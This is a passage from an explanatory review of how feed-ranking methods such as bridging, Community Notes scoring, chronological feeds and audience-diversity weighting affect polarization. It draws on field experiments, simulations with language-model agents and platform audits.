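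Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) write in *Birdwatch* that findings of this kind helped inspire work on bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that a platform could increase exposure diversity and count that as success while making relations between the camps worse.

Later experiments have mostly found no backfire. The economist Ro'ee Levy asked people to subscribe to news organisations with opposing views, and their affective polarization fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations (cited in Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). The large Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020, including the one by Nyhan and colleagues that raised the share of cross-cutting content, found no measurable effect on polarization.

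The Bail and Levy experiments may not conflict. Bail's bot reposted politicians and campaigners as well as news, and his team measured positions on policy. Levy's participants received news, and the reported effect was on their feelings towards the parties. Someone's views on immigration can harden without increasing their dislike of the other party. A month of opposing messages can harden some people's positions, but this doesn't seem to be the usual result of a more mixed feed.

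### Audience diversity as a sign of reliable news

Audience-diversity weighting has a different rationale, that a politically mixed readership may indicate better journalism. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* by matching the browsing records of 6,890 Americans to reliability scores for 3,765 web domains. The scores came from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate sites from 0 to 100.

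Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). The team measured a site's diversity as the variance of its visitors' positions. A site that only strong Democrats visit scores 0, a site with equal numbers of visitors at all seven points scores 4, and a site with half its visitors at each extreme scores 9. Oddly, a site that only independents visit also scores 0.

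The number of visitors to a site (on a logarithmic scale) had almost no correlation with its reliability score (0.03). Audience diversity had a correlation of 0.38 with the score after adjusting for the audience's average position. Weighting visitors by the number of pages they viewed lowered this to 0.22. The link was much stronger among sites with mostly Republican audiences than among those with mostly Democratic audiences, where it was weak and, by page views, indistinguishable from zero.

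The team then added diversity to a collaborative filtering recommender for websites. The ordinary recommender tended to suggest less reliable sites than people had chosen for themselves. The version with diversity suggested more reliable ones, and suggestions improved most for people who had been visiting the least reliable sites. It was slightly less accurate at predicting what people would visit. The loss was statistically significant only for short lists, but it still matters because position bias makes the top few places the most important.

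The test covered only sites that participants had visited anyway, and it scored whole sites instead of articles. It also did not show whether the new recommendations were more politically varied for each user, which is what matters for echo chambers. Attackers could fake a mixed audience with automated accounts, though Bhadani and colleagues point out that platforms already have many ways to detect these.

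### Community Notes, term by term

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). To decide which notes everyone should see, Wojcik and colleagues built a model that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

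predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who likes most notes.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's intercept, meaning the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

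The model infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is left or right. People who agree about many notes end up with similar values of f_u. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) uses the sign of this number to divide raters into two camps.

Recommenders often use this method, called matrix factorization, to predict what each person will like. Ranking notes by f_u × f_n would be proximity ranking. Wojcik and colleagues estimate that term so they can exclude it, and they score each note by i_n alone, which is the same for every viewer.

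The algorithm chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint number, so the model uses viewpoint to explain ratings wherever it can. X labels a note helpful and shows it publicly if i_n is at least 0.40, and labels it not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and thresholds in its replication of the core model.

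An invented example shows the effect. Suppose left raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right raters −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. With many ratings, the model settles close to these values:

| Ratings | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps say helpful | 0.70 | 0 | Published |
| Left says helpful, right says not helpful | 0.20 | 0.50 | Not published |
| Only left raters respond, and all say helpful | 0.12 | 0.58 | Not published |

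In the last row, the prediction for left raters has to reach 1, so i_n + f_n must equal 0.7. Many pairs satisfy this, but the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy, so the pair with the smallest total penalty has f_n five times as large as i_n (f_n = 0.58, i_n = 0.12). The model thus attributes most of the one-sided approval to shared viewpoint. Only approval from right raters, which a left-leaning f_n can't explain, would push the intercept above 0.40. Birdwatch's earlier rule accepted any note with at least 84% helpful ratings, so this note would have passed.

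The same penalty slows publication. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that every note effectively starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose intercept would settle at 0.70 needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.50 needs 36. At least 178,783 notes meet every other condition of the core model but fall short of the 0.40 threshold.

Another weakness is that X still gives each rater a single viewpoint number, which has to represent their views on both immigration and a foreign war. A note could therefore count as bridging while it splits people along a divide the model doesn't represent.

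Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users, showing some people a misleading post with a note and others the post without one. In December 2021, notes that the algorithm chose made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. But the team also used that survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In the next survey, of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Republicans found the algorithm's notes more helpful than notes from the baseline methods by about ten percentage points, and Democrats by about three. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

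These results concern notes beneath posts, not the order of a feed. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that X was testing a way to identify posts that people with differing opinions like. According to Social Media Today, X told users that the pilot's ratings wouldn't affect a post's reach but might later help spotlight such posts. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for notes on its platforms, where a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten.

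### Five rankers on real feeds

Researchers have tried bridging on simulated platforms, but Stray and colleagues tested it on people's own feeds. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that could change what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The team randomly assigned 2,729 to a control group with normal feeds and the rest to one of five rankers. In the table, an asterisk marks a result with p < 0.05.

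| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization (standard deviations) | Minutes a day on X | Quality of experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised compassionate, curious or reasoned posts and comments | −0.015 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | +0.48* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | +0.36* | −0.064* |
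| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51* | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news outlets | −0.044* | +0.19 | −0.068* |

Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other, which averaged about 40 points on a 100-point scale, shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run rise of about 0.6 points a year. About half of the change in their index came from people cooling towards their own party.

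Diverse Approval is the only one of the five rankers that ranks by approval across camps, and it had the smallest estimated effect. Its margin of error is wide enough to include the effect of the most successful ranker, so the difference may be due to chance. It also used an AI model's ratings instead of real likes. The model rated how valuable average Republicans and average Democrats would find each post on a scale from 1 to 5, and a post qualified if both scores were at least 3. The team did not systematically validate these ratings. A platform with real likes from both camps might do better.

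None of the five estimates shows a rise in affective polarization, so the results do not support the worry that such feeds backfire. This includes the estimate for Challenging Stereotypes, which deliberately showed people views that clashed with their expectations. However, that ranker also filtered out outrage and strongly partisan posts, so it differs from one that simply boosts the other side. Its users reported a worse experience, which suggests that such feeds can annoy people without making them more hostile.

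The effects are small, and only three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed significantly, one of them for the worse. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, and the extension didn't work on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. A separate experiment that ranked hostile posts lower on X found a slightly larger effect without using cross-party approval.

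### Bland posts and missing minorities

People in the Diverse Approval group spent about a sixth less time on X than they otherwise would have. This fits the common objection that bridging favours content nobody minds. A cat video with 40 likes from each camp would rank above both posts in the example at the start of this section, and Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging could fill feeds with cat videos. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) raises the related risks that AI-based bridging lifts generic posts at the expense of real discussion and that users learn to imitate its signals, for example by asking sarcastic questions that look like curiosity.

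One reply is to apply the rule only among political posts. Stray's team did this by replacing political posts only with other political posts and keeping at least 15% of the feed political. Ovadya and Thorburn also note that diverse approval doesn't require agreement, because people can value an opponent's argument and still reject its conclusion. Users of Diverse Approval spent less time on X but didn't report a significantly worse experience, so they weren't necessarily bored and may instead have had fewer arguments to join.

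The objection about minorities is harder to answer. Revel and colleagues illustrate it with six users, three in each of two camps, and a platform that picks three comments to highlight. The three comments with the most cross-camp approval all appeal to the same two moderates, one from each camp. In each camp, the other two members share a favourite comment, but it scores nothing because the other camp rejects it. Four of the six users therefore see no comment they like.

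The proposed remedy is justified representation, a condition from voting theory. If a platform with n users picks k comments, then in any group of at least n/k users who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of a comment in the final list. In the example, n/k is 2, so both neglected pairs qualify. The platform picks the highest-scoring list that meets the condition.

Requiring that each group be represented need not displace many bridging comments. If users fall into three clusters, each with one comment that all its members like, three places are enough to represent everyone, and a list of ten has seven left for bridging. In an experiment with comments on campus protests, the requirement improved representation without worsening other measures of conversational quality. It also needs no data on race or religion, since it groups people by what they approve of.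 But it protects only groups above a certain size, such as a tenth of users for a list of ten, and it counts a group as represented even if only one member likes a chosen comment.

Representing both camps doesn't help when they agree on something harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn note that some people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that expresses it would score well. They suggest extra constraints on what a platform may promote. Some critics also argue that social change needs conflict and that certain divides shouldn't be bridged. Ovadya and Thorburn answer that bridging aims to make conflict more constructive, not to end it, and that engagement ranking already shapes conflict with much less scrutiny. This is a fair point about the status quo, but it leaves open who should decide which divides a platform bridges.

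### Feeds without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead gives users a way to avoid personalised ranking. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender "not based on profiling", as quoted by Risco and Lleonart-Anguix. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their preferences, interests or behaviour.

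| Ranking | Does it profile anyone? |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | No, it needs only the list of accounts the user follows |
| One popularity list for everyone | No, it needs only total counts for each post |
| Proximity ranking, out-party boosting or personalised engagement ranking | Yes, it needs an estimate of the viewer's politics or tastes |
| One bridging list for everyone | Not the viewer as such, but it may infer the viewpoints of the people who rate posts |

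On this reading, a plain popularity list qualifies. TikTok chose this option in August 2023, announcing that European users who turned off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. It is less clear whether a bridging list qualifies. The list can be identical for every viewer, but a system like Community Notes places each rater on a scale of viewpoints, and a strict regulator might call that profiling.

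The legal option therefore prevents a platform from sorting people by their politics, but it doesn't guarantee a varied feed. A shared popularity list can still put the majority's posts first and favour extreme ones, as in the earlier examples.

Users also have to choose the option. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. If people act on these preferences, those who see the most posts will be the least likely to switch. A platform could instead rank by what users say they want to see, as researchers have tried on Twitter, but people may well ask for posts from their own side.

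## Simulated platforms populated by language-model agents

Outside researchers can rarely change how a whole platform ranks posts, so some build small platforms and fill them with simulated users. The numerical models of proximity ranking represent a user as a point on a line that moves by a fixed rule. In these newer simulations, a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, plays each user. It reads posts as text and decides what to do next, so wording and topic can matter as well as political position. But the results depend on how well the LLM imitates a voter.

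### One step of a simulation

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform with 500 simulated users, called agents, and ran it for 10,000 steps. It works as follows:

- Before the run starts, a program draws respondents from the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and turns each person's answers into a description called a persona. The persona covers age, income, religion, party, ideology and interests. Respondents also rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. The program turns ratings of 90 or more into "You love" statements and ratings of 10 or less into "You hate" statements.
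- At each step, the program picks an agent at random and shows it ten posts. Five come from accounts the agent follows. The other five come from strangers, and the program favours those with many reposts.
- The LLM reads the persona and the feed, then either reposts something or writes a new post about a news headline.
- After a repost, the LLM sees the author's short public biography and follower count and decides whether to follow the author.

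The last decision, whether to follow, makes the follow network grow, and the network then determines half of the agent's next feed. Ranking affects this process only indirectly. It determines which strangers an agent sees, but the agent must repost a stranger's post before it can choose to follow them.

### Three feeds in 2023

An early simulation of this kind, by Törnberg and colleagues, covered a single day in July 2020. It used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to generate the behavior of 500 agents. Each agent followed a fixed set of 30 others, mostly with similar politics. Agents shared news stories with a comment, then liked or commented on each other's posts.

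The researchers compared three feeds. The share of cross-party likes in the table follows from the E-I index, which equals 2s − 1 when s is the share of cross-group ties. Toxicity is an automated score of how rude or disrespectful the posts were.

| Feed | E-I, comments | E-I, likes | Cross-party share of likes | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most liked and commented posts from followed accounts | −0.89 | −0.97 | 1.5% | 0.09 |
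| Most liked and commented posts from anyone | −0.70 | −0.78 | 11% | 0.13 |
| Posts from anyone, ranked by likes from the party opposed to the author's | 0.33 | −0.18 | 41% | 0.07 |

The first two feeds both rank by popularity, so the difference between them comes from the pool of posts each draws on. Including posts from strangers increased cross-party contact but also made the feed's posts nearly 50% more toxic. Agents replied to posts from the other side that upset them, and the replies pushed those posts higher in the feed.

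The bridging feed had the most cross-party contact and the least toxicity. Its success is partly due to the choice of measure, because a feed that ranks posts by cross-party likes will collect more of them. The comment and toxicity results are better evidence, since the ranking rule doesn't directly use either. But the simulation covered one day, only about 30% of the agents had liked or commented by the end, and no human readers had yet judged the conversations. The researchers called the findings preliminary.

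### Six changes to a growing network

Larooij and Törnberg let the follow network form during the run instead of fixing it in advance, and used a newer model, GPT-4o-mini. On the basic platform, the E-I index for follows averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of follows crossed party lines.

Attention was also very unequal. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which compares the follower counts of every pair of agents:

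G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × average)

Here xᵢ is the number of followers of agent i, and n is the number of agents. Suppose five agents have 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 followers, an average of 2. The gaps in follower count over all 25 ordered pairs of agents add up to 64, so G = 64 / (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.64. If one agent had all ten followers, G would reach its maximum for five agents, 0.8. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.

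On the basic platform, the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top tenth of agents had 75–80% of followers, and a tenth of posts got 90% of reposts.

The pair then tried six changes, each in a stronger form than a commercial platform would probably adopt. The first four altered only the five posts from strangers.

| Version of the platform | What changed | Followers of the most-followed agent | Average followers |
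|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 203 | 6.9 |
| Chronological | Strangers' posts appear newest first | 56 | 6.9 |
| Downplay dominant | Posts with fewer reposts rank higher | 132 | 7.4 |
| Boost the other party | Posts by political opponents rank higher | 188 | 6.9 |
| Bridging attributes | Posts that show empathy or reasoning rank higher | 168 | 5.9 |
| Hide social statistics | Agents can't see repost and follower counts | 190 | 8.4 |
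| Hide biographies | Agents can't see authors' biographies | 192 | 6.1 |

Chronological order reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because posts no longer gained visibility from earlier reposts. Chronological order didn't reduce political segregation. Unlike in the usual chronological feed, half of the posts still came from accounts the user didn't follow.

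On the basic platform, strongly partisan agents had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly more reposts (0.09). These links are weak, each accounting for about 1% of the variation, but the chronological feed had the unwelcome effect of strengthening them. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when nothing filters the feed.

Boosting posts from the other party had almost no effect. If agents chose among the posts they saw with a fixed bias towards their own side, showing them more opposing posts should have noticeably increased cross-party follows. The small effect suggests that agents rejected opposing posts almost regardless of how many they saw.

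Bridging was the only change that noticeably reduced segregation. It moved the E-I index from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of cross-party follows rose from 8% to 13%. If the index covers all follows, the average agent gained about 0.2 cross-party followers and lost about 1.2 same-party ones, because agents followed fewer people overall. One of the five runs of the basic platform also scored −0.74, so chance could explain part of the gap. Unlike the rule Törnberg and colleagues tested, this one uses software to score the text of each post, regardless of who liked it. Posts with high scores crowded out the rest, so inequality rose slightly.

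Larooij and Törnberg conclude that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms, because people see new accounts through reposts and repost what they agree with. The chronological version of their platform supports this better than the basic version, because segregation stayed high after engagement ranking was removed. In the basic version, half of the feed consists of popular posts from strangers. Both versions, however, use the same agents with the same personas.

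### Recommending people or posts

A platform can widen what users see by suggesting new contacts or by showing them individual posts from strangers. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared these approaches in a simpler simulation, in which 100 agents discuss remote work. Each agent has an opinion from −1 to +1 and a level of stubbornness, but does not remember earlier posts. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post and its contacts read it. The LLM returns each reader's new stance in words, and the program converts it back into a number.

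Recommending people added 200 links to the network before the simulation started, which raised the average number of contacts from about five to nine. Recommending posts did not change the network but showed each post to four extra readers. The researchers chose these numbers so that both methods would add roughly the same amount of reading.

They also compared two ways of choosing whom to connect or show a post to:

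- Structural selection favours pairs who share contacts. Its score, the Jaccard index, is the number of shared contacts divided by the number of contacts that either person has. Two people with five contacts each, two of them shared, score 2/8 = 0.25.
- Opinion-weighted selection follows a random walk from contact to contact, starting from one agent and returning there with a probability of 15% at each step. The walk prefers contacts with similar opinions. From an agent with one contact 0.2 away and another 1.0 away, it goes to the nearer one 64% of the time. The agents it visits most often score highest.

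Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64. Every kind of recommendation raised it, by amounts ranging from 0.05 for links chosen based on shared contacts to 0.12 for posts chosen by the opinion-weighted walk.

Some of the increase came from agents reading more posts. With recommendations, they read as many posts in about 113 steps as they otherwise would in 200. With each run stopped at that point, the variance was between 0.68 and 0.72, only 0.04 to 0.08 above the baseline. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the same setting, about 0.15. The two selection methods also produced similar variances, 0.68 and 0.69 for links and 0.68 and 0.72 for posts. One likely reason is that the program gave each community its own average opinion at the start, so agents with shared contacts already tended to agree.

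Recommendations that added very large numbers of links or readers sometimes produced less polarization than those that added moderate numbers, perhaps because they also brought together agents who disagreed.

The team also tested how agents' opinions shift after reading a post. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post, without changing its stance, cut the average move towards the writer from 0.23 to 0.06, although a numerical model would treat the two posts as identical. After a post from the opposing side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases, depending on the LLM. Even a more moderate post from their own side made them more extreme in 18–23% of cases. Neither response can happen in a bounded-confidence model, and most experiments with people have found no such backfire. Some of the simulated polarization may therefore be an artifact of the LLMs.

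### Preferred posts against random ones

Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, compared a random feed with one that matches each agent's preferences. They modelled 100 agents on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, 73 Republicans and 27 Democrats. An LLM inferred each agent's personality and interests from the corresponding user's tweets.

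| Measure | Preference-based feed | Random feed (three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns spent resharing | 50.6% | 8.0–8.4% |
| Links between the parties, against the level expected without homophily | 10% fewer | 4–6% more |
| Random-walk controversy | 0.69 | 0.42–0.54 |

Random-walk controversy is higher when someone who follows reshares at random tends to stay in their starting camp. On all three measures, the preference-based feed looks more like an echo chamber. It did not change the agents' politics, since under either feed 86–89% of them kept the leaning of the person they imitated.

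The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. Each run gave 100 agents ten turns, but the preference-based network contains about 500 reshares and the random ones only about 80 each. The researchers also ran the preference-based feed only once. Modularity, which measures how cleanly a network divides into groups, was slightly lower for the preference-based feed (0.375) than for the random ones (0.416–0.428), contrary to the main finding. This is weak evidence against that finding because sparse networks tend to score higher on modularity by chance, but it is another reason to avoid comparing networks with such different numbers of links.

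### When small settings change the result

A simulation involves many choices unrelated to ranking, such as how many posts fit in the feed and how much agents remember. If these choices change the outcome as much as the ranking does, we learn little from comparing rankings.

To test this, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated 100 agents discussing whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Agents saw posts only from their contacts, and their stances never changed. The team measured stance assortativity, which is 0 if agents repost and reply without regard to stance and 1 if they interact only within their own stance group.

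The researchers first varied the starting network, rewiring it so that every agent kept the same number of contacts but had slightly more or fewer like-minded ones. Final assortativity was 0.142 in the least like-minded network, 0.247 in the middle one and 0.287 in the most like-minded one. The share of interactions within the same side was 46% in the least like-minded network and 54% in the other two. A simulation could therefore pass or fail a test for echo chambers depending on its starting network, even with the same ranking rule. This limits what each simulation can show, because real networks also vary in homophily.

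In the same paper, doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. But *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up five months later, found that feed length made a difference of only 0.001 with the same LLM, GPT-5.2, and of 0.008 to 0.015 with three others. Two settings that had made no significant difference in the first paper did in the follow-up. Changing how often agents were active shifted assortativity by 0.07 to 0.11, and changing the length of their memory shifted it by 0.06 to 0.09 in three of the four LLMs.

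The largest shift came from rewriting personas from bullet points into prose with the same information, which lowered assortativity by 0.194 with GPT-5.2. That is more than the difference between the least and most like-minded starting networks in the earlier paper. Agents still chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but they aimed it at the same post or person only 55.1% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rewriting changed assortativity by only 0.002. A result from one LLM with one persona format can therefore be due to the choice of model or format.

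Limits in the simulation software can also hide part of an effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared a chronological timeline with two algorithmic ones. Agents were more active on the algorithmic timelines, but the usual cap on actions per step hid part of the difference.

Even when a simulated effect goes in the same direction as the effect in people, its cause may be different. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), agents engaged mostly with posts at the top of the feed, as people do. But people scroll down and stop, whereas an LLM receives the whole feed as one long text and gives some parts more weight than others. The simulated effects of adding news to a feed matched the direction of those in an earlier study of human users, but not their raw size.

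### Personas that are too partisan

Larooij and Törnberg's results raise an obvious question: did the platform separate the parties, or did the personas? Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this on the same simulated platform, with ten runs per setting. They removed three kinds of sentence from the personas, one after another:

- the lists of people and groups that the agent loves or hates
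- the agent's party, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
- the agent's vote in 2020

Even after all three cuts, agents kept a political identity. Their personas still included, for example, a slightly liberal leaning and the national problems they considered most important.

The team first gave the agents a questionnaire. With full personas, the gap between agents' warmth towards their own party and towards the other was 15 points larger than among the survey respondents they represented. Every Democratic and Republican agent called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. The agents were therefore polarized before they had seen any posts.

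On the platform, agents with full personas formed almost no cross-party ties. Removing the love and hate lists alone didn't change this. Removing the party sentence as well produced the largest shift, moving the share of cross-party follows towards the 21.5% that an earlier study found among US state legislators on Twitter. That share corresponds to −0.57 on the E-I scale, while the best of Larooij and Törnberg's feeds reached −0.74. The pattern held in four LLMs, and under both a chronological feed and one that boosted the other party.

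No version of the persona matched every real-world figure, and Michailidis and colleagues don't claim to have found the right one. Without the love and hate lists, agents' warmth towards the parties matched the survey, but they still wouldn't follow opponents. Republican agents came close to the real rate of cross-party follows once the sentence about their party was removed, while Democratic agents did so only when the sentence about their vote was removed too. By then, the warmth gap was smaller than among the survey respondents. The benchmarks are also imperfect because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians. Ordinary users are probably less partisan, which would make the full personas look even less realistic.

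The researchers suggest that this happens because survey respondents give an opinion on every topic but are not always asked how much they care, and each answer then becomes a standing instruction in an agent's persona. Someone who briefly told an interviewer that they disliked the other party becomes an agent that acts on this dislike at every step. Telling half of the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it did not weaken the effect. Editing only the public biographies also made little difference, which fits Larooij and Törnberg's finding that hiding them barely mattered.

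Results are sensitive to an agent's personality as well as its party. Bin Tareaf kept the feed the same and changed the agents' average personality. Opinions on gun control, measured on a scale from −3 to +3, ended with a variance of 1.34 in the ordinary society, 0.30 in one with very agreeable agents and 2.71 in one with very neurotic agents. In a typical run, 98% of agents in the agreeable society ended on the same side, making it an echo chamber with no opposing camp.

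### Which ranking results hold up

The most reliable result is that chronological order spreads attention more evenly than engagement ranking. Under engagement ranking, reposts make a post more visible, which brings it more reposts, and this loop can operate whether or not agents hate the other party. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a similar loop among people choosing songs. Hashemi and colleagues found that AI agents follow the crowd far more than people do, so the size of the fall in the Gini coefficient is less reliable.

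The finding that chronological order and out-party boosting leave segregation unchanged is much weaker. If agents refuse to follow opponents whatever they see, no change to the feed can reduce segregation. The simulation can then show that ranking doesn't overcome extreme partisanship, but not that it makes little difference to ordinary users. A better test would repeat all six changes with less partisan personas. Michailidis and colleagues used only two feeds, so their results don't settle whether bridging would work better among less partisan agents.

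Bridging improved cross-party contact in both studies that tried it, even though they used different rules, so the direction of the effect is plausible. Its size is uncertain because the first study partly measured the same thing its feed rewarded, and the change in the second was no larger than the difference between some runs of its basic platform.

Two simulations, one by Ferraro and colleagues and one by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, also support the claim that matching posts to users' preferences produces more like-minded interaction. However, they compared recommendations with random posts or no recommendations. Neither compared a feed based purely on popularity with one based purely on political closeness, so they don't show which rule would create stronger echo chambers. The evidence that selecting by opinion is worse than selecting by shared contacts is weaker still, because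 the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* suggests a more demanding use of the method, in which researchers publish a simulation's predictions before testing them on real users.

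## Audits of what platforms show their users

Audits can show what X or TikTok puts in front of people, which simulations can't. Early audits mostly measured how much content people saw from the other political side. Later ones also examined what that content was like, which matters because a feed can show people more of the other side just by picking opponents' most hostile posts.

### Four audit designs

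Researchers mostly use four designs, and they often combine them.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds | Collect the ranked and chronological feeds of the same user at about the same time | Ranking from a change of inventory, if the ranked feed adds posts by strangers |
| Browser extension | Ask volunteers to install software that records, and sometimes changes, what they see | The platform's choices from the user's own scrolling, searching and clicking |
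| Sock puppets | Run test accounts with controlled behaviour | How the platform treats real people from how it treats brand-new accounts |
| Internal platform data | Analyse the company's records, including posts that users could have seen but didn't | Users' choice of friends from the platform's friend suggestions |

The chronological feed is a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral because it favours accounts that post often. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) also notes that people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so earlier rankings influence the baseline.

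Browser extensions capture real people's feeds, but only those of volunteers, and usually only on desktop computers. The feed may also be a small part of what volunteers see. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, recorded the tweets that 243 Americans loaded in late 2023. In a normal week, two-thirds of those tweets appeared outside both the ranked and the chronological timelines, such as on profile pages.

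Internal data cover far more people, but researchers need the company's cooperation to use them. Twitter once kept a random 1% of its users on a chronological feed, which let researchers compare them with everyone else. The researchers found that ranking amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources, a result Wang and colleagues cite.

### The amplification ratio

The Twitter study introduced the amplification ratio. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, adapt it for accounts that use both feeds and express it as a percentage change:

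amplification = (rate in ranked feed ÷ rate in chronological feed − 1) × 100%

The rate is the share of posts with some property, such as a right-wing stance. The team averages the rates across days and accounts before dividing, because on many days an account's chronological feed contains no toxic posts, and a ratio for that day would mean dividing by zero.

Suppose 10 of 100 posts in a user's chronological feed lean right, compared with 14 of 100 in the ranked feed. The amplification is 14/10 − 1, or +40%. The ranked feed contains 60 posts from followed accounts and 40 from strangers, so the 14 posts could have got there in different ways:

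| | Right-leaning posts from followed accounts (of 60) | Right-leaning posts from strangers (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers' posts lean further right | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Ranking favours right-leaning posts from followed accounts | 10 | 4 | 14 |

The ratio is +40% in both cases. In the first, right-leaning posts from followed accounts appear at the same 10% rate as in the chronological feed. The whole increase comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, and it could occur even if the platform picked their posts at random from a right-leaning pool. In the second, the ranking changed the mix of posts from accounts the user chose to follow.

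A large percentage increase can also be a small change in the feed. In the data that Morosini and colleagues collected on X, toxic posts were amplified by 39.2%, but rose only from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Political posts were amplified by 14.2%, rising from 38.0% to about 43.4%, a much larger change in what users saw.

### Facebook from friends to clicks

The first large audit, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), used Facebook's internal data to follow political and other serious news through each stage from sharing to clicking. It covered 10.1 million American users who stated their ideology in their profiles, and classified each story by the politics of the people who shared it.

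The table shows the share of stories that were cross-cutting, meaning they came mainly from people on the other side. The first two rows are the study's figures, and the last two apply its estimates of how much ranking and clicking reduced cross-cutting stories relative to like-minded ones.

| Stories | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
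| Shown after ranking | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Clicked | about 21.5% | about 30% |

Friends made by far the largest difference for liberals. For conservatives, friends and clicks mattered about equally, and ranking mattered least. The paper concluded that individual choice limited exposure to cross-cutting stories more than the algorithm did. Its estimates support this for conservatives, who were 17% less likely to click on such a story, while ranking made these stories 5% less likely to appear. For liberals, ranking had a larger effect than clicks, at 8% compared with 6%.

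All three researchers worked for Facebook, and people who state their politics in a profile are not typical users. Part of the largest effect may come from Facebook's friend-suggestion algorithm. Messing later acknowledged that the paper had ignored this possibility.

The 2023 study by González-Bailón and colleagues repeated this audit. It found that ideological segregation was higher in the news users engaged with than in the news available to their feeds, and that a large part of the news was seen almost only by conservatives. Messing objected that the rise in segregation after ranking depends on counting news by website instead of by individual web page.

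The segregation index, which runs from 0 to 1, can differ greatly depending on whether audiences are measured by website or by article. Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals read one article on a website, and 10 conservatives and 90 liberals read another. Measured by website, the audience is evenly mixed and the index is 0. Measured by article, the average conservative reads something with an 82% conservative audience, and the average liberal reads something with an 18% conservative audience. The index is the difference between these shares, 0.64.

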